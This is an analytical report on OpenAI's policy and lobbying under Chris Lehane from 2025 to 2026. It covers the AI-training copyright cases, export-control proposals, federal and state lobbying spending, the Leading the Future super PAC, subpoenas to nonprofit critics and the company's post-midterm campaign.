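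### Creators' objections

More than 400 actors, directors and musicians wrote to the White House in March 2025 to oppose OpenAI's and Google's submissions. They said the companies could afford to license creative work but wanted a special exemption to exploit it for free. ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023, as saying "AI companies simply need to pay fairly". The newspaper also says that ChatGPT sometimes repeats its articles word for word and that OpenAI used its journalism to build products that replace it.

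OpenAI replies that such copying is very rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from one side's expert and covers only part of the complaint. A close summary can replace an article without repeating its wording, and the publishers also object to copying during training, whatever the model later produces.

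### The Copyright Office and the courts

The US Copyright Office published a draft of its report on AI training in May 2025. The office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It found that commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing content exceeded the established limits of fair use, especially when the copies were pirated. It also accepted a theory called market dilution, under which large numbers of AI-written books can harm authors even if none of the books copies theirs. The day after the draft appeared, Trump fired the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who sued to keep her job.

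Three cases have shaped the law so far:

| Case | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025) | Training on books was highly transformative and fair; keeping a library of pirated books was not | District court; Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025) | Meta won because the authors had not produced good evidence of market harm | District court; Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be unlawful |
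| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (appeal decided September 2026) | Training a rival legal search engine on Westlaw's summaries was not fair use | The system was not generative AI |

*Ross* is the first federal appeals court decision on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). It does not bind the New York court hearing OpenAI's cases. The judges also treated *Ross* as an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is much less like a newspaper than Ross's search engine was like Westlaw, but the news publishers will dispute this, since they accuse OpenAI of building substitutes for their work.

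### The Justice Department's intervention

Trump said when he launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book their models learned from. The administration went much further on 1 September 2026, when the Justice Department filed a 20-page statement of interest in the cases against OpenAI. Such a statement lets the government argue a point in a lawsuit to which it is not a party. The filing was almost exactly what Lehane had requested 18 months earlier.

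The department's reasoning was also close to his. Its lawyers called training highly transformative and wrote that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). They rejected the market dilution argument as "deeply flawed". They also argued that only the largest technology companies could afford licenses, so a ruling against OpenAI would leave the market to those few. But they took "no position" on whether a licensing system was feasible, which leaves their argument incomplete, because the harm they predicted depends on how such a system would work and what it would cost. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who signed the filing, wrote that the administration would never let a misreading of copyright law put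 the country behind "our foreign adversaries" (Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*).

The Justice Department's filing was a big win for OpenAI, but Sag notes that the judge is free to ignore it. The department also said that fair use for training does not necessarily cover what a model produces. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, so it may not represent the considered view of the government's copyright experts. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports that the news publishers asked the court to give the filing no weight because it ignored the evidence in the case and the Copyright Office's work.

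### The cases against OpenAI in late 2026

A dozen lawsuits by authors and news organizations are now before one judge, Sidney Stein, in Manhattan. In September, both sides asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Publishers, record companies and the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions backed the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, library associations and technology trade groups backed OpenAI. The authors and OpenAI had filed their last briefs by 24 November, and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

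The court may rule partly for each side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Such a ruling would give OpenAI what it asked for in 2025 but still leave it owing money to publishers.

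### The AI diffusion rule and OpenAI's revision

The Biden administration wrote the AI diffusion rule to control both advanced chips and the most capable models, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) outlines. The rule's national caps on computing power are easiest to understand as numbers of Nvidia H100 chips. The table compares the rule's tiers with Lehane's version.

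| Tier | AI diffusion rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 close allies; no national caps | Allies, plus countries that commit to democratic AI and pose little risk of passing chips on; no national caps |
| II | Most other countries; about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with more for approved companies | Only countries with a history of letting chips or other American technology reach Tier III |
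| III | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes; almost no access | China, its allies and other embargoed countries; existing controls, possibly extended to more chips and components |

The rule put Poland, for example, in Tier II, although it belongs to NATO and the European Union. A Polish startup could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, but larger orders would normally have counted toward the national cap of 50,000. Poland could have doubled the cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and companies that passed a security review could have bought more. Under OpenAI's plan, Poland would almost certainly have moved to Tier I, with no cap. In return, its data centers might have had to exclude Huawei chips, avoid ties with Chinese military and intelligence services, and stay under the control of companies based in Tier I countries.

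The United Arab Emirates is harder to place. Lehane reserved Tier I for countries that use AI to promote their citizens' freedoms, and the UAE, a monarchy that bans political parties, would struggle to qualify. But he limited Tier II to countries that had let technology leak, so a government that restricts freedom but guards its chips carefully fits neither tier.

Lehane also wanted "global bans" on Huawei chips and other CCP-aligned infrastructure. He suggested extending export controls on China to chips needed for large-scale inference, which means running a trained model. That description would fit Nvidia's H20, which Anthropic named as a chip it wanted restricted. Lehane was less keen on controlling the export of models, and referred to controls on model weights, "if any".

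Lehane explained the plan using two terms from business pitches, "total addressable market" (everyone who could conceivably buy a company's product) and "serviceable addressable market" (the part the company can realistically reach). He defined the total market as the whole world apart from China and its few allies, and the serviceable market as the countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails". In his plan, the government's job was to help as many of those countries as possible to commit. This is an unusual way to describe a security policy, because it uses the sales of American AI companies as a measure of democracy's success.

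### Export policy after the rule

The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. The department promised a replacement but gave no date. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. That objection applies to any system of tiers, including OpenAI's, with its smaller Tier II. The same day, the department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. The warning was close to what Lehane had asked for, but he wanted a coordinated international ban.

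In July Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the export program in the Action Plan. Groups of companies can propose export packages for particular countries, and the government can support the best ones with loans and guarantees. This is Lehane's idea of "winning diffusion" without the condition that buyers commit to democratic AI.

The administration loosened chip export controls on China, contrary to OpenAI's request. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for case-by-case approval in January 2026. By the measure used in export rules, the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Supporters argued that the sales would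 keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Lehane had made much the same argument for selling to everyone except China.

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help governments develop data centers and adopt its products on "democratic AI rails". The program's first project, a one-gigawatt data center complex in Abu Dhabi, was announced nine days after the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule. Projects in Norway, Britain and South Korea followed. The Abu Dhabi deal may keep the Emirates from relying on Chinese suppliers, which is a reasonable security goal, but it seems unlikely to make the country more democratic.

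### Does commercial interest discredit the argument?

Critics say OpenAI used competition with China to justify requests that would make it money. The pattern of the requests supports them. Fair use would save the company licensing fees, and a larger Tier I would give it more customers and more places to build. Tighter controls on China would cost it very little, since it does not offer its services there, while Nvidia would lose sales. Lehane was noncommittal about limits on exporting model weights, where the same argument might have restricted OpenAI.

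But a policy can be correct even if a company profits from it. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) similarly says the Justice Department has no credibility but is right about fair use. Digital rights groups and librarians also support OpenAI's legal position, and most have no obvious financial stake in it.

This independent support is for the claim that training is transformative, which doesn't depend on whether China has an AI industry. Under copyright law, judges weigh the purpose of a use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Competition with China is not one of the listed factors. The China argument mattered more in persuading politicians. It is stronger on exports, because export controls exist to protect national security, but it supports strict limits on sales to China better than loose limits on sales to other countries.

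### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda has no section on copyright or export controls and does not mention China. It does support protection against "unauthorized digital replicas", which the March 2025 submission had left out. OpenAI said the agenda was not exhaustive, so the omissions don't prove that it has changed its position.

OpenAI is clearly still pressing its case on copyright. Rijo reports that on 30 October it published a post called "Fair use benefits everyone", with excerpts from 20 court filings, and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". The post quoted none of the briefs for the publishers. It quoted Sag, among others, whose brief formally supported neither side, according to Hendrix.

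OpenAI has less reason to press its 2025 export plan because the national caps it wanted to remove never took effect and the government now promotes American AI abroad. Only the plan's proposal for tighter control of chip sales to China remains unmet, and the June agenda does not include it.

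## How did OpenAI's lobbying grow under Chris Lehane?

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to nearly $3 million in 2025, and it spent another $2.2 million in the first half of 2026. Lehane joined in April 2024, after the increase had begun, and Anthropic's spending grew even faster, so he probably doesn't explain most of OpenAI's increase. His influence is easier to see in the company's methods, which came to include state-by-state lobbying, a ballot measure and public campaigns. He also had some part in creating Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Leading the Future spent more on defeating one candidate for Congress than OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 through the first half of 2026.

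### Lehane's career before and at OpenAI

In the 1990s Lehane worked in the Clinton White House, where he and Mark Fabiani handled the press during the investigation of the Clintons' Whitewater property investments. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, describes how they flooded reporters with documents, hoping nobody could condense them into a damaging story. Colleagues called the pair the "Masters of Disaster", and Lehane used the name for a 2012 book on damage control, whose ten commandments include "Respond with Overwhelming Force".

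Lehane became Airbnb's head of global policy in 2015, when San Francisco was about to vote on Proposition F, a ballot measure to restrict short-term rentals. He organized the company's hosts and customers, pressured city politicians and offered tax agreements to doubters. Voters rejected the measure.

Lehane joined the cryptocurrency investment firm Haun Ventures in 2022, began advising the exchange Coinbase in 2023, and helped set up Fairshake, a super PAC that campaigned against crypto's critics in the 2024 elections. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* quotes Coinbase's chief operating officer, Emilie Choi, as saying that crypto was "on the brink of extinction" in the United States until Lehane helped. He now sits on Coinbase's board.

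Lehane was a consultant to Altman in November 2023, and advised him when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. He joined the company the following spring. In August 2024, he took over global policy from Anna Makanju, who had led OpenAI's outreach to lawmakers when Altman was asking for federal licensing. As chief global affairs officer, Lehane now handles lobbying in Washington and the states, relations with foreign governments, and much of the company's public case for data centers.

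Lehane's approach in California resembled his work at Airbnb. In the fall of 2025, Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, proposed a ballot measure on AI and children. OpenAI responded with a less extensive measure, which Common Sense called a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". The two then agreed on a joint proposal. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told Lapowsky that Lehane had led the decision to compete because he felt an urgency about protecting children. The rival measure gave OpenAI a share in writing rules that it would otherwise have had to oppose or accept.

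### Federal lobbying by the numbers

Federal law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies, including lobbyists' pay and outside firms' fees. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from PowerMap (2026), a website that compiles lobbying data. Those for 2025 and early 2026 come from the Revolving Door Project, and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

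| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | Probably all in the last quarter |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $440,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly $3 million | Just under $750,000 |
| January–March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.02 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The annual totals make the growth look more sudden than it was. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) reported that OpenAI spent $340,000 in the first quarter of 2024, a rise of 30%. That implies it spent about $260,000 in the last quarter of 2023, which would be its entire total for that year. If so, quarterly spending rose a little under fivefold in two and a half years. OpenAI spent the $340,000 before Lehane started that April.

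*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the government watchdog POGO, put combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second. POGO seems to count more spending than the company totals do. Its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million. POGO's combined total therefore doesn't give a comparable third-quarter figure for OpenAI, but it suggests that the industry's lobbying was still growing.

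OpenAI spends less on lobbying than Anthropic, which has about the same public profile in Washington but fewer consumer products to defend. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, slightly more than OpenAI, and then more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spends far more than either company. It spent $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026, five times as much as OpenAI, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported $5.9 million for the third. The gap has narrowed since the end of 2025, when Meta was spending about seven times as much as OpenAI, based on the totals in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

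In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported lobbying on subjects including copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. These filings list subjects but not the company's position on them, so they can't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists asked for the same things in private as Lehane did in public.

### What the federal filings leave out

The filings exclude lobbying of state governments. Revolving Door Project found that OpenAI had reported spending over $300,000 in California for the 2025–2026 legislative session and nearly $140,000 in New York for 2025. In Illinois, where it supported SB 315, it had hired a lobbying firm but not yet reported any spending. These sums are small compared with the federal total, even though much of OpenAI's strategy depended on the three states.

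Federal lobbying totals also exclude advertising aimed at the public and money for elections, which is by far the largest omission. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, before the 2026 midterms. That total includes money from both sides of the regulation debate, since Anthropic has funded a group that supports stricter rules.

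### The policy team

According to a 2026 analysis by Issue One, OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. By May 2026, the company had a new Washington office, where Lehane gave an interview for Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI*.

Many of OpenAI's hires have ties to the politicians who will decide on its requests. Ann O'Leary, who had been Newsom's chief of staff, became vice president of global policy. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI added three people for state policy in September 2026. Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, took charge of the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for Georgia's Republican House speaker, took the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, a former cybersecurity executive, took state cyber defense.

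The larger policy operation caused friction inside the company. A former employee told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence had contributed to the departure of some safety-focused staff. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, wrote in a farewell message that his team was turning into an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Bourgeois said the team's work was rigorous and that Lehane had pushed to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former Biden administration economist, as chief economist. These accounts don't establish whether the company held back research for political reasons.

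### Leading the Future and the Bores race

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway. It opposes what it sees as a patchwork of state AI laws and backs sympathetic candidates through one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans. Like Fairshake, it tries to discourage politicians from regulating the industry.

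Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group's advertisements had little to do with AI and accused him of enabling deportations because he had worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company with immigration enforcement contracts. Bores has said he left Palantir over that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, co-founded the company. Bores told Lapowsky that the group had declared its opposition to him more than a year before the election to scare other lawmakers.

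Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group spent $8.2 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by just over 4,000 votes. The margin was small enough that the advertisements may well have decided the race, though Lasher also had the support of Representative Jerry Nadler. But the result did little to prevent regulation, as Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

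By mid-October the super PAC had spent $28.4 million and reported no new donations in the latest quarter, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving. Groups that favor stronger rules were raising money from AI company employees, among others. Yildirim (2026) noted in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that several of OpenAI's own staff had donated more than $200,000 to one of these groups.

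Brockman and his wife, Anna, had promised $50 million but stopped after paying half. In a June message to colleagues, Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on OpenAI, and that he had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from employees.

### How independent was the super PAC of OpenAI?

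OpenAI says Brockman gave in a personal capacity. On 1 June 2026 it added that it "does not direct the activities" of Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations".

Reports agree that Lehane was involved with the group at the start. Lapowsky writes that its founders drew on his advice and modeled it on Fairshake. She also cites The Information's report that he "provides informal advice" to the group. Revolving Door Project cites The Wall Street Journal's report that he took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies.

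Critics give Lehane a larger role. Hashim and Irwin write that he and Brockman "helped found" the group, which is a reasonable summary if advice at the start counts as founding. Revolving Door Project calls setting it up one of his first acts at OpenAI, but the group launched a year after he took over global policy. Its view that OpenAI's statement contradicts the press reports is only partly right, because a company can decline to direct a group that one of its executives helped to plan. OpenAI's claim to have no visibility is harder to believe if Lehane was still advising the group, but none of these accounts shows that he chose its targets or approved its spending on Bores.

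The super PAC has complicated OpenAI's support for state safety laws. Brockman's money helped to defeat the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which the company now presents as a model for Congress. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the two positions are consistent because the industry would write the rules in both cases. Indeed, OpenAI welcomed the law only in its amended form, and Lehane praised Hochul for harmonizing it with California's.

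The timing suggests that OpenAI and Leading the Future diverged simply because OpenAI changed its policy. When the super PAC began, OpenAI was still asking for relief from state laws without binding federal rules, which was close to the group's support for preemption. OpenAI changed its position in 2026, while the super PAC kept spending in support of the old one.

### The subpoenas to nonprofit critics

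In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Some nonprofits opposed the plan, as did Elon Musk, a co-founder who was already suing OpenAI. Encode, a small AI safety group, filed a brief opposing the restructuring in Musk's lawsuit. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed the leaders of several nonprofits, including Encode.

A sheriff's deputy took a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. It demanded all documents on his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's advocates and denied that Musk was funding Encode. The group had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had previously funded.

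OpenAI's Jason Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". The company told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, was in charge of them. Her article appeared in Transformer, whose publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was behind other opposition to its restructuring. Its demand for communications about SB 53 is harder to defend, because the bill had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Even if the company did not mean to intimidate anyone, a small nonprofit has to spend far more to answer a broad legal demand than OpenAI spends to send it.

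Lehane's critics see his methods in the subpoenas. In a talk at Amherst College, he said a company under attack should expose its opponents' backers and make them pay "some type of price". The subpoenas fit that advice, but that doesn't show he ordered them.

### The campaign after the midterms

Lehane planned a new campaign for the weeks after the election of 3 November 2026, when he expected Washington to be less friendly to AI companies. *OpenAI's post-election power play* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the plan two days before the vote. OpenAI would build on its earlier call for binding safety rules by proposing mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful AI systems, and it would lobby Congress for them more aggressively. Lehane said the aim was to keep people in control of the technology. The plan, as reported, included no threshold at which a limit would apply and no agency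 to enforce it. Those details matter because OpenAI's June blueprint had ruled out any government power to block a model.

The rest of the campaign concerned data centers, jobs and international standards. OpenAI would offer agreements to communities that host data centers and propose state laws to give residents a say in how companies build them. It also wanted people to call the sites "AI compute campuses". Lehane argues that the new name fits because the sites can transform a local economy in ways that older data centers did not, and the company points to a project in Pike County, Ohio, with thousands of promised jobs. The name would change little for residents who worry about electricity bills or water, but the agreements could, depending on their terms.

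On 2 November Politico published Lehane's memo "2028: The AI Election", which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, summarizes. He compares 2028 to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency and went on to create the New Deal. His five questions for candidates cover:

- safety and human control;
- taxes;
- children and jobs;
- affordability;
- competition with China.

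Lehane's sharpest warning in the memo is about a moratorium on data centers. He imagines Democratic candidates raising their hands for one at an early campaign event, and the United States losing its AI lead to China six months later for lack of computing power. He writes that such a pledge could be the 2028 version of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. He offers no evidence that a moratorium would have so large an effect so quickly, and the argument closely resembles the one he made about copyright in March 2025. He also says OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations that blamed AI for higher household electricity bills. Even if the analysts are right, Americans have their own reasons to worry about those bills.

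According to the memo, Lehane's polling found that 66% of voters support continued AI development, including 53% who want stronger safeguards, while 24% favor a pause. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. People can support AI in general and still not want a data center nearby. Together, the two polls help explain why Lehane paired safety rules with offers to local communities.

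Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, a bigger victory than the House majority VandeHei and Allen had thought likely. OpenAI is preparing for a longer contest over data centers by backing the American Infrastructure Alliance, a group that wants to set standards for data centers and head off moratoriums. The group plans to start work in 2027 with local politicians in states such as Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to Yildirim.
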